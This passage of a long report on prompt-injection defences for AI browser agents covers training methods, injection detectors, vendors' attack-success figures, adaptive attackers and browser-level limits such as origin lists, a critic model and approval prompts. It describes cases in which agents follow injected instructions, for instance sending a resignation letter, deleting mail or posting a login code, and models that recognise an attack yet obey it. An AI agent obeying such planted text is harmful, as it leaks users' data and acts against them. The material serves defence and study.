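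The successor, SecAlign, also gives the model an example of what to avoid. Each training item consists of an input *x* with an injection in its data, a good reply *y⁺* that answers the user, and a bad reply *y⁻* that obeys the injection. Training minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(*y⁺*|*x*) / π₀(*y⁺*|*x*)] − β log [π(*y⁻*|*x*) / π₀(*y⁻*|*x*)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the same probability before training, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The value falls when the good reply becomes more likely than it was before training and the bad reply less likely. StruQ rewards the good reply but doesn't directly penalize the bad one. SecAlign reported that even optimized attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. In 2025, Meta released Meta-SecAlign, a set of larger models trained with a version of the method. Peng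 and colleagues' trained attacker nearly always beat this defence.

### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

In all these methods, a word gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. *ASIDE* (ICLR 2026) instead gives instructions and data different embeddings. The software labels each token as instruction or data. An instruction token *t* enters the model as its usual embedding *E(t)*, and a data token enters as *R·E(t)*, where *R* is a fixed 90-degree rotation. In the simplest case, *R* takes the coordinates in pairs and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The "add" in the user's request and the "add" in a review then start out as vectors at right angles to each other.

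The rotation adds no parameters and keeps every vector's length, so an existing model can learn to use it through further training. In the developers' tests on open models, the rotation raised scores on SEP, the test of whether a model answers questions hidden in its data, and made injections less successful even without training on attacks.

ASIDE shows the model the source of each token, but the model still has to act on that information, and its later layers still mix tokens from both sources. The method also separates text only into instructions and data, so the "Add to basket" button on a shop's page and the review below it would both count as data. Only whoever trains the model can add the rotation, so a browser company that rents its model from a laboratory can't use the method on its own. Egor Zverev, the first author of *ASIDE*, has since moved to a different kind of defence. In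 *SPIDES*, Zverev and colleagues class training a model to separate instructions from data, the instruction hierarchy and filters as probabilistic measures, and judge them ineffective against attackers who adapt.

### Screening pages with a detector

A detector is a second model that decides whether a page contains an injection. It doesn't have to do the user's task, so it can be small and use little compute. If it flags a page, the browser can withhold that page from the agent. Ordinary pages are full of instructions, such as button labels and help texts, which makes injections harder to detect.

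In November 2025 Perplexity published BrowseSafe, a set of 14,719 web pages for training and testing detectors. The attacked pages contained synthetic injections, and many harmless pages contained innocent passages that resembled injections. Perplexity also fine-tuned an open model as a detector. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was about 0.90 out of 1.

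The successor, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), draws on attacks from the live web. Its data came from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier in the product had flagged about 603,000 of these pages, and simple text patterns supplied most of the other candidates. Three large models each classified every candidate twice by whether it tried to redirect an agent, and a page passed if at least four of the six results were positive. Of almost 1.1 million candidates, 58,036 passed. Even if the product's classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct by this standard.

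After further checks, the researchers kept 32,187 of these injections word for word, rewrote the pages around them to protect privacy, and added 6,488 cases from the first BrowseSafe. Each attacked page has an otherwise identical copy without the injection. The collection includes shared documents, emails and forum posts, which the study of Common Crawl largely missed. But it contains only attacks that the product's classifier or the text patterns detected, so it can't show how many evaded both.

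The twins also shape the training. Let *f(x)* be the detector's score for a page, *x⁺* an attacked page and *x⁻* its twin. Chen and colleagues minimize

½ [ BCE(*f(x⁺)*, 1) + BCE(*f(x⁻)*, 0) ] + λ log(1 + exp(*m* − *f(x⁺)* + *f(x⁻)*)).

The first part, binary cross-entropy, penalizes wrong answers on either page. The second part, weighted by λ, penalizes the detector unless it scores the attacked page at least about *m* higher than its twin. A detector that had only learned to give forums high scores would score both pages the same, and the second part would penalize it.

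Half of the 18,350 test pages contained an attack, so the share of missed attacks can be calculated from the reported accuracy and false alarms. The table compares BrowseSafe-Guard, the researchers' 0.8-billion-parameter detector, with two general models that received a prompt describing the task.

| Detector | Form of the page | Attacks missed | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 2.1% | 1.4% |
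| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | About 20% | 4.0% |

The small detector has an advantage here because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. It costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models.

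A vendor can reduce false alarms by changing the score at which the detector raises an alarm, but the detector will then miss more attacks. At one such setting, BrowseSafe-Guard flagged only 1.2% of harmless accessibility trees but missed about one attack in six. The choice matters because attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million in their web archive. At a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, a browser that read a million such pages would raise about 14,000 false alarms and encounter only about eight pages with injections. The detector may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary pages than on the twins, which imitate pages that once held an attack, and email may contain more attacks than the public web. But even at a much lower false-alarm rate, most alarms would be wrong, which makes it tempting for a vendor to choose a setting that raises fewer alarms.

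The prompted models caught fewer attacks when the same attacks reached them as Markdown, a plain text format, instead of HTML. Detection fell by 4.17 percentage points for attacks that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, and by about 14 to 16 points for preference overrides, false offers of tools and attempts to give the agent a new role.

### Recognizing an attack and following it anyway

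Models often follow injections that they can detect. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models each attacked page twice, once with the question of whether it contained an attack and once with the user's task. In 74% of the 11,035 cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model also flagged the page in the other test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8%, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

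The test counted any movement toward the injected instruction, including a change of tone, so these rates are a poor measure of harm. The agent's prompt also told it to finish everything without pausing for confirmation. Still, the result explains why vendors run a separate detector instead of just asking the agent to watch for attacks as it works. Whether a model uses its ability to recognize attacks seems to depend on the task it has been given.

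### The developers' figures

Anthropic was the first large vendor to publish a success rate for attacks on its browser agent. In August 2025 it opened Claude for Chrome to 1,000 paying users. It had tested 123 cases in 29 scenarios, with the agent working without asking for approval. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, a fake email from an employer led Claude to delete the user's messages for supposed security reasons. Simon Willison called the 11.2% rate "catastrophic", according to Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate*.

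That November, Anthropic released a new version and tested it against a stronger attacker, an automated system that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Anthropic described this as a meaningful risk and did not consider the problem solved.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an attacker of its own, a language model trained to write injections against the Atlas agent. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal. Before committing to an injection, the attacker could test a draft in a simulator, which ran the Atlas agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used this record to revise the draft. Outside attackers don't see that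 reasoning, so OpenAI hoped to find attacks before they did.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent a letter of resignation to the user's boss. OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks found this way and shipped the new version to all Atlas users. It published no success rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the training helped.

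The 2026 figures are more detailed, but they cover different products and attackers. Several concern agents that control a whole computer or write code, so they are an indirect guide to browsers.

| System | Attacker's budget | Success without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer | 1 attempt | 17.8% | |
| The same | 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
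| Claude Opus 5 in a browser | 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 15 ready-made attacks | 1.0% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 writing code | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 31 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon, agent tasks | 15 attacks | 2.3% | |

The first two rows come from VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is a developer's public report on a model's tests. The zero for Opus 5, reported by The Decoder, depended on Auto Mode, a safeguard that inspects what the model reads and separately blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but even if those scenarios were a fair sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence.

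Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the browser attacks used to test Fable 5.1 were developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then replayed. Some still worked on later models without the added safeguards. Replaying attacks shows whether old weaknesses persist but reveals less about weaknesses that only the new model has.

The 1.0% in the table comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. People competing for prizes wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked on several models. The benchmark has 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer control. Most of the successful attacks against Fable 5.1 were in computer control, where the success rate was 4.1%. In 23% of all runs, another safeguard had redirected the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the results partly reflect that model,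 although the two models resisted attacks about equally well.

Scores on such a benchmark become outdated quickly. When Opus 5 came out, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. A few months later, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, they succeeded against the same model 4.8% of the time. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The models were unchanged, but the test's rules about handing requests to older models were different, so the new attacks may not explain all of the rise.

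In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI model safety, which it funds itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest prompt injection rates, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and an open Nvidia model came last at 94.3%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least on its tasks, but lists no injection rate for it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi calls the model's resistance to injection "world class" but complains that many scores in Google's safety report on Gemini 4 are hard to interpret.

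### What a 1% success rate means after 100 attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others. All 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A success rate that seems negligible for one attempt therefore gives an attacker who tries enough times a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and some published figures are higher than it predicts while others are lower.

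The results for Opus 4.6 show the first departure from independence. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once within eight attempts, and would be nearly certain to succeed long before the 200th. The real attacker needed 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Fable 5.1's coding results are similar. With safeguards, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, which under independence would mean at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 18.

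This is probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. If scenario *i* has its own success rate *pᵢ*, the share of scenarios broken after *n* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)*ⁿ*, which is never higher than the value the formula gives for the average rate. For example, an attack that always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others also has a 1% success rate, but it still breaks only 1% of scenarios however often the attacker repeats it. An average of 1% per attempt is thus compatible with anything from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts, even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. The average rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many scenarios were broken at least once.

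Attackers succeed more often when they learn from failed attempts. Chen and colleagues built an attacker, BrowseSafe-Adapt, that starts with an injection found on the web. If the injection fails, a second model analyzes why, and the attacker rewrites the text and tries again. Against an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the original injections succeeded on 4.0% of tasks. At that rate, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed 28% of the time. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 79% of tasks within eight attempts.

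Attempts on different people aren't independent either. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. The agents reading it may all run the same model, so the attack will tend to succeed or fail on them together. At a 1% success rate, a given email could therefore take over hundreds of agents or very few, rather than about ten.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

The best-known study of adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks designed for each. Some of the defences targeted jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others targeted prompt injection.

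The defences fell into four groups. Spotlighting and two others changed the prompt. StruQ, Meta's version of SecAlign and Circuit Breakers changed the model through training. Four were detectors, including PIGuard, which was designed to avoid false alarms, and Google's Model Armor. The last two used a hidden check, such as a secret phrase that the model should repeat unless it has followed an injection instead.

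The researchers used gradients where they had access to the model's internals, and reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search where they didn't. In the search, a language model proposed many versions of an attack, kept the ones that came closest to working and varied them again. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The success rate exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, including above 95% against spotlighting and 96% against Meta's SecAlign. Among the detectors, PIGuard had the lowest rate, at 71%. The competitors found a successful attack for every scenario.

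The study shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of security, because nearly all of these defences had such a result. It doesn't show that a current commercial browser would fail nine times in ten. Most of the defences were academic prototypes, and the attackers had generous budgets and often received a score after each try, which a stranger posting a review would not get.

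BrowseSafe-Adapt supports this with newer models and web tasks. It allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. "Answer" goals required the agent only to tell the user something false or useless, while "state" goals required it to change something, such as a file or a message.

| Agent's model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Answer goals | State goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
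| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The four models looked about equally safe against the original injections. They differed more against adapted injections, and the gap was widest for the goals that matter most to someone with a logged-in account. Training evidently helps, since Sonnet 5 followed injections with state goals less than a tenth as often as Kimi K2. None of the models tested is its developer's latest, and the researchers ran them without the vendors' full set of safeguards.

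Adding a detector helped less than its test scores suggest. The researchers put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of the agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it blocked 94.5% of the original attacked pages. But within 64 attempts, the attacker still succeeded on 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the detector. Nearly all the successful attacks used text that the detector had let through. The detector did slow the attacker, raising the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0. It also blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

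Users would have had little chance to notice the successful attacks on stored data or settings, because in 182 of the 194 cases the guarded agent also completed the user's task.

### Whether to treat injection as a risk to manage

In a December 2025 post, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. On this view, vendors should make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, watch for new ones, and limit the damage from those that succeed.

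There is a good case that imperfect defences can make AI browsers safe enough to be worth using. People still use email even though some fall for false login pages, and banks have never eliminated card fraud but keep losses low enough for cards to be worth using. Criminals have limited time and money, so a defence that doubles the number of attempts they need may drive many of them to easier targets. Repeated attempts also leave traces in real use, and a vendor that finds a new attack can retrain its model and update every browser within days. Anthropic says that the attacker in its own tests optimizes directly against the scenarios and gets many tries at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent and risk exposure with every failure. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were mostly crude, which is consistent with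 real attacks being weaker than those in tests.

The opposing argument is that a success rate is an average over a particular list of attacks, but an attacker has no reason to choose from that list at random. Anyone can install an AI browser, test attacks privately on their own copy, and publish only the version that works, so the first attack a victim encounters may follow many earlier attempts. LoginTrap developed its attacks on stand-in models and didn't need the target's model.

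The comparison with banks also leaves out why fraud is manageable. A bank can reverse many payments, cap what a thief can spend and refund the customer, but an agent that posts a one-time code or a medical record on a forum can't take it back. A low attack success rate may be enough where a mistake is easy to undo, such as a wrong laptop in the basket, but it is harder to accept when a single successful attack exposes an entire mailbox.

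In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) call training, prompting and detection heuristic, because they make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule out any particular outcome. To get guarantees, they assume instead that once a model has read an attacker's text, the attacker can dictate everything it writes. This assumption is much too pessimistic for a model like Fable 5.1, against which attackers in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts only 1.0% of the time. But it lets a designer work out the worst possible outcome without predicting how well the next model will resist attacks, because that outcome depends only on which actions the surrounding software would still carry out.

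## Limiting where the agent may go and what it may do

A browser agent acts through the browser's software, which can block it from opening a page or sending a form even when an injection fully controls the model. Suppose an agent is comparing laptops, and an injection in a review leads it to try to open the user's webmail. The attempt fails if the browser allows only the shop's site for this task. But someone has to decide which sites and actions a task needs, often before the agent has seen any pages, and a limit on sites doesn't prevent harm on the shop's own site.

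### Chrome's origin sets

Google published its security design for Chrome a few weeks before it launched auto browse. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) accepts that any model reading web pages is vulnerable to injection and describes several layers of protection around the model.

For each task, Chrome's design keeps two lists of origins. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can also click and type on pages from read-writable ones. An agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and orders them from a grocer would need write access only to the grocer. Chrome withholds the content of frames from unlisted origins from the model, which would keep many hostile advertisements out of its context. The agent can send the information it gathers only to read-writable origins.

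The planner, which in Chrome reads the pages and chooses the actions, can't extend these lists by itself. Before it can open an unlisted site, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task. Chrome runs the same check when a page redirects the browser to a new origin. The checking model doesn't see web content, so instructions in a review can't reach it directly. Web addresses can also carry stolen data, as in the leaks that Trail of Bits demonstrated, so a fixed rule limits model-written addresses to known public ones.

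Page content can still influence the lists indirectly, because an attacker who has fooled the planner can choose which sites it proposes. If the user asked for the best price on a laptop, webmail should look irrelevant, but another computer shop run by the attacker would look relevant.

Chrome's first version was simpler than this design and tracked only the read-writable origins. In the Washington tests of early 2026, Chrome with Gemini still read a frame from another origin, which suggests that the limit on reading wasn't yet in force.

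The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, gives more detail. Before the agent's tab opens a new page, the browser goes through these checks:

1. A company's own policy can allow or block the address outright.
2. Chrome's built-in lists can do the same.
3. If the new page has the same origin as the current one, the browser opens it.
4. If the page is on a list of sensitive sites, the browser asks the user, unless the user has already approved that origin.
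5. Any other page opens if its origin is already on the task's approved list. Otherwise the browser treats the origin as new.

By default, Chromium asks about sensitive sites but opens new origins without requiring confirmation. It also lets some actions add an origin to the approved list just by requesting it. Comments in Chromium's code describe a "dark launch" mode, in which the browser checks a new origin with Google's server and records the answer, but opens the page regardless. Google could use this mode to learn how often the check would interrupt people before enforcing it.

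Chrome may behave differently on a particular computer, because Google can change these defaults remotely and may check relevance on its servers before an action reaches the browser. But in this version of the code, the browser's own check on new origins was still optional.

Attacks can succeed even when the list is strictly enforced. In Hossen's experiment with consent screens and webhooks, the browser could visit only the sites that belonged to the scenario, yet every attack succeeded without further defences. The consent screen had a different origin from the page the user wanted summarized, but both were on the list. A relevance check might have kept the consent screen off the list, since a summary doesn't require it. It would not have helped against the webhook attacks, because the agent needed the settings page to finish the setup the user had asked for.

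### A critic that doesn't read the page

In Chrome's second layer, another Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action the planner has chosen serves the user's stated goal. If the critic rejects the action, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content. This protects it from instructions planted for it in a product review, and simplifies its task. If the user wants a laptop and the planner proposes opening the account settings, the critic can veto the action without the text of any page.

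The same isolation prevents the critic from checking facts. If a review misleads the planner into treating the sponsored laptop as the lightest, the planner will propose adding it to the basket. The critic can't check the page, so the action appears to serve the user's goal. The critic is therefore better at catching control-flow hijacking than data injection.

The metadata could be a weak point too. Parker doesn't specify which details of an action the metadata includes. If it includes a button's label, a hostile site could give a harmful button a harmless name. If it includes text that the planner is about to type, an attacker who controls the planner could use that text to send messages to the critic. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly".

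Google's post gives no success rate for attacks against the critic or the origin lists. It describes automated tests that generate hostile sites and a reward of up to $20,000 for researchers who breach these boundaries.

By August 2026 the design had not changed much, at least in public. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again describes the critic and the limits on origins as protections for auto browse, this time for companies, and again gives no measurements. It adds that an agent can't reach data that the employee using it isn't allowed to see. This is a sensible upper limit, but it doesn't stop a confused deputy from misusing the rights that the employee does have.

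### Labels for text that crosses between sites

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, lets the agent visit any site but controls the text it carries between sites. For example, it would apply when the agent has the user's address from a shop's order page in its history and is about to answer a question on a forum.

When the agent reads the order page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the label https://shop.example. The question on the forum gets the label https://forum.example. Each time the model writes something, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. If *J* is the set of those items and *O(j)* the set of origins attached to item *j*, the new text *x* gets the labels of all of them:

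*O(x)* = ⋃ *O(j)*, for all *j* in *J*.

An answer that draws on both the address and the question therefore carries both labels. Just before the agent types it into the forum, ordinary code compares the labels with the forum's origin. The shop's label doesn't match, so the browser stops and shows a pop-up that names the two origins and lets the user approve or deny the transfer.

SOPGuard could label everything the model writes with every origin visited so far, instead of asking the model to choose the labels. But after a visit to the shop, every later forum post would trigger a warning, even if it had nothing to do with the shop. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the model's labels overlapped with labels assigned by people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with two to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up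 to eight origins.

Some labelling mistakes are harmless. If text from two sites loses one of its labels and the agent writes it on a third site, the remaining label still triggers the warning. The dangerous mistake is labelling private text as coming from the page where the agent is about to write it.

An attacker can try to cause that mistake, because the model that assigns the labels also reads the hostile page. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on 100 cases. Hand-written attacks hardly raised the number of leaks, and optimized ones raised it slightly but needed far more attempts. One reason is that text copied word for word often matches an entry already in the database, so SOPGuard doesn't need the model to identify its source. The attacker also has to mislead the model into both leaking the data and misreporting the source. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may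 exist.

SOPGuard cut the violation rate on SOPBench, the researchers' test of leaks between sites, to 0.00, with or without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the extra calls to the model cost money. The share of tasks completed didn't change measurably on any of four benchmarks.

The result of zero violations means that SOPGuard stopped and asked the user whenever it should have. Under the researchers' definition, a transfer that the user approves is not a violation, because the user has authorized it just as if they had copied and pasted the text. Whether data would still leak in practice depends on how people respond to the pop-up, which the study didn't test.

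SOPGuard also uses the same boundary as the same-origin policy, so it can't stop leaks within a single site. But its check treats http://example.com and http://www.example.com as different, so a company that uses several host names for its service could get warnings about its own data. The check also ignores clicks, so the hostile consent approvals in Hossen's experiment would not have triggered it.

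### Rules for requests instead of clicks

A rule against buying anything for more than $50 is hard to enforce on an agent's clicks, because clicks have no fixed meaning. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead applies such rules to HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request to make a purchase or delete a file, and these requests are much more regular than clicks. For example, to add an SSH key, which gives its holder access to an account's code, the browser sends a specific type of request to a specific address on GitLab, a site for storing code.

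An early experiment by the same team shows why the level at which a rule applies matters. They barred an agent from navigating to a certain website, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A rule on requests would have blocked the visit, since both routes end in the same request to the site.

CELLMATE, which runs as a Chrome extension, can't determine what a request means from its raw form. It therefore relies on an "agent sitemap", a file in which the website's developers list the requests that matter and give each a name and description. An entry for Amazon might name a certain request "PlaceOrder" and specify where the total appears on the checkout page. The developers, or another trusted party such as a company's administrator, also write policies. Each policy allows an action, denies it, or allows it on a condition, such as a total no higher than a given amount.

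CELLMATE then sets the limits for a task as follows:

1. The user types a request, such as viewing the Amazon basket and checking out if the total is under $50.
2. A language model works out which websites the request names.
3. For each site, the model picks the smallest set of policies that the task needs, and fills in values such as the $50.
4. The user reviews the choice in a dialog and can correct it.
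5. The extension checks every request from the agent's session against these policies, and blocks requests to unrelated sites.

The model that picks the policies receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions. The agent hasn't opened any pages for the task yet, so no web page can influence the choice. After the user confirms the policies, only the user can change them.

Three commercial models chose the right policies for between 94% and 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. Filling in the values was harder. On shopping tasks that required them, the models got both the policies and the values right in 26 to 31 of 32 cases. In one error, the user wanted to add a sofa under $300 to a wish list, and the model granted permission to put it in the shopping basket. Mistakes like this can block the task, give the agent a permission it doesn't need, or both.

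To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and replaced it with scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly. They took 12 goals on GitLab from WASP, a benchmark for attacks on web agents. The goals included deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's SSH key, while the user's tasks were to comment on a problem report or upvote it. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. In a separate test, it increased page loading time by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries and by 15% with 300. This delay is small compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action.

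The 12 attacks all needed requests that the policies didn't allow, so the test shows that the enforcement works but not how many attacks would fail overall. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's other attacks, which take place on Reddit and are mostly for phishing and harassment. Posting a comment there is a legitimate action and only the content is harmful, but CELLMATE doesn't judge the content of permitted comments. An agent allowed to comment on GitLab could likewise post a secret it had read earlier.

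Conditions, such as a spending limit, narrow what an allowed request can do. An agent with a $50 limit on each order could still check out two baskets worth $49 each, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one purchase. It has to read the total after the page updates, or it might approve an order based on an old price.

In the laptop example, suitable policies would let the agent view products and change the basket but not place an order or open the account settings. A hostile review could still lead the agent to add the sponsored laptop to the basket. The user would then have to correct the basket, which is much better than having bought the wrong laptop.

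This precision requires a lot of work from others. Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap for 51 GitLab functions by hand, and a site has to update its sitemap whenever the relevant requests change. Where the sitemap is missing an entry, CELLMATE gives no extra protection. It also can't yet interpret WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates. The user also has to name the website, so CELLMATE rejects "purchase a coffee maker" because it doesn't specify where.

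### Fewer logins and fewer sites

Some limits work without a sitemap or a second model. Meng and colleagues cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which he described in June 2025 as three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: accessing private data, reading untrusted content, and sending information to the outside. Browser agents have all three as soon as they can read and click in a logged-in browser. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

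Several simple limits would have broken the chain of steps in the Comet attack, which ended with the agent posting the user's email address and login code on Reddit:

| Limit | Where the attack would stop | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works without the user's logins | It can't see the account page or Gmail | The summary could be false |
| The browser blocks webmail | The agent can't read the code | The agent could post the user's email address |
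| The agent has its own browser profile, logged in only to Reddit | It can't see the account page or Gmail | The agent could post on Reddit as the user |
| The agent can read pages but not click or type | It can't request the code or post a reply | The summary could be false |

Atlas offered the first of these limits as a logged-out mode for its agent. This mode works well for research on public pages, but the agent can't do anything that needs an account, which includes much of what people want an agent for.

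Blocking specific sites limits the user less, because the agent can still help everywhere else. Anthropic's first preview of Claude for Chrome, for instance, kept the agent off financial websites. But a vendor can list banks much more easily than it can list every site where a user keeps something private. The DuckDuckGo detour showed that the block also has to apply to page loads, not just to the model's commands to navigate.

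A separate profile is one way to follow Brave's advice to keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. The profile has its own cookies and starts without any logins, so the user can log in to only the one site that a task requires. The protection weakens if the user keeps adding logins without removing them.

Meta, which makes the Llama models, turned the trifecta into a design rule in its *Agents Rule of Two* of October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, it proposes that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session:

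- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties and can't start again with an empty context, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions that do harm without sending data to anyone, such as deleting a file or placing an order.

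Buying the laptop needs all three, because the agent reads reviews, uses the customer's account and changes the basket. The user could have a logged-out agent choose a laptop and a fresh, logged-in session put it in the basket, but the product page in the second session also contains reviews, which are untrusted input. And if a review has misled the first agent, the second will add the wrong laptop. On a typical shopping site, following the rule therefore means having someone check the agent's work.

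An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. Willison objected to a diagram in Meta's post that marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. An agent without access to private data can still post abuse or fill a website with false entries.

### Asking the user

All these designs leave some decisions to the user. Chrome asks before the agent opens a site on its sensitive list, which covers areas such as banking and medical information. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Chrome also tries to pause before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential steps. Berschadski's August 2026 examples of such steps are finalizing a contract, submitting a financial transaction and sending a mass email. Microsoft's agent in Edge for Business hands logins and payments back to the user.

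A list of sensitive sites works the same way every time, but recognizing a consequential action is less certain because software or a model first has to work out what a button does. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", and that Google is still improving its classifiers for unclear cases. If the classifier misses an action, the agent won't pause to ask the user.

When the browser does ask, the user needs enough information to answer. SOPGuard's pop-up shows the origins involved. A user who has asked the agent to send an order number from a shop to a friend on Discord expects a warning about text moving from the shop to Discord. If an injected message has added the user's home address to that text, the warning still shows the same two origins, so the user can't detect the addition from the origins alone.

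How often the browser asks for approval also matters. In an evaluation by Zverev and colleagues, SOPGuard requested 0.22 approvals per completed task, while their own system, which also checks flows within a site, requested 1.84. A user who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would get about 4 requests from SOPGuard and 37 from the stricter system. Nearly all would be for harmless actions, so always clicking "approve" would almost always be right. People who form this habit, known as approval fatigue, will probably approve the rare attack too.

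Older browser warnings offer some evidence of how people behave. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware or phishing. People evidently heed some warnings, and a warning's design and subject make a large difference. An agent's question is harder in one respect, because it interrupts a task that the user delegated to avoid thinking about it.

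Zverev and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by assuming an ideal user who can always tell a harmless request from a dangerous one. This is a reasonable way to test the software on its own, but it means that their results, like SOPGuard's 0.00, are what the design could achieve if users always answered correctly.

Designers limit the number of questions put to the user in different ways. Wang and colleagues have the model trace which sources it used so that SOPGuard doesn't warn about unrelated ones. Parker promises to tune Chrome's checks to reduce unnecessary friction and reserves confirmations for a few important moments. Meng and colleagues ask once, before the task begins and before a hostile page can make a bad action look necessary, as the note did in Hossen's consent attack. But the user has to approve a general permission, such as spending up to $50, without knowing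 what the agent will buy.

Chrome sometimes goes further than asking for approval and leaves the final step to the user. In Google's example, the agent puts a T-shirt in the basket, stops at the payment page and asks the user to complete the purchase. The user has to look at the shop's own page and press its button, which takes more attention than dismissing a pop-up. They may also notice that the basket contains the wrong item, an error that SOPGuard, CELLMATE and a list of allowed origins would not have blocked.

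## Planning the task before reading the page

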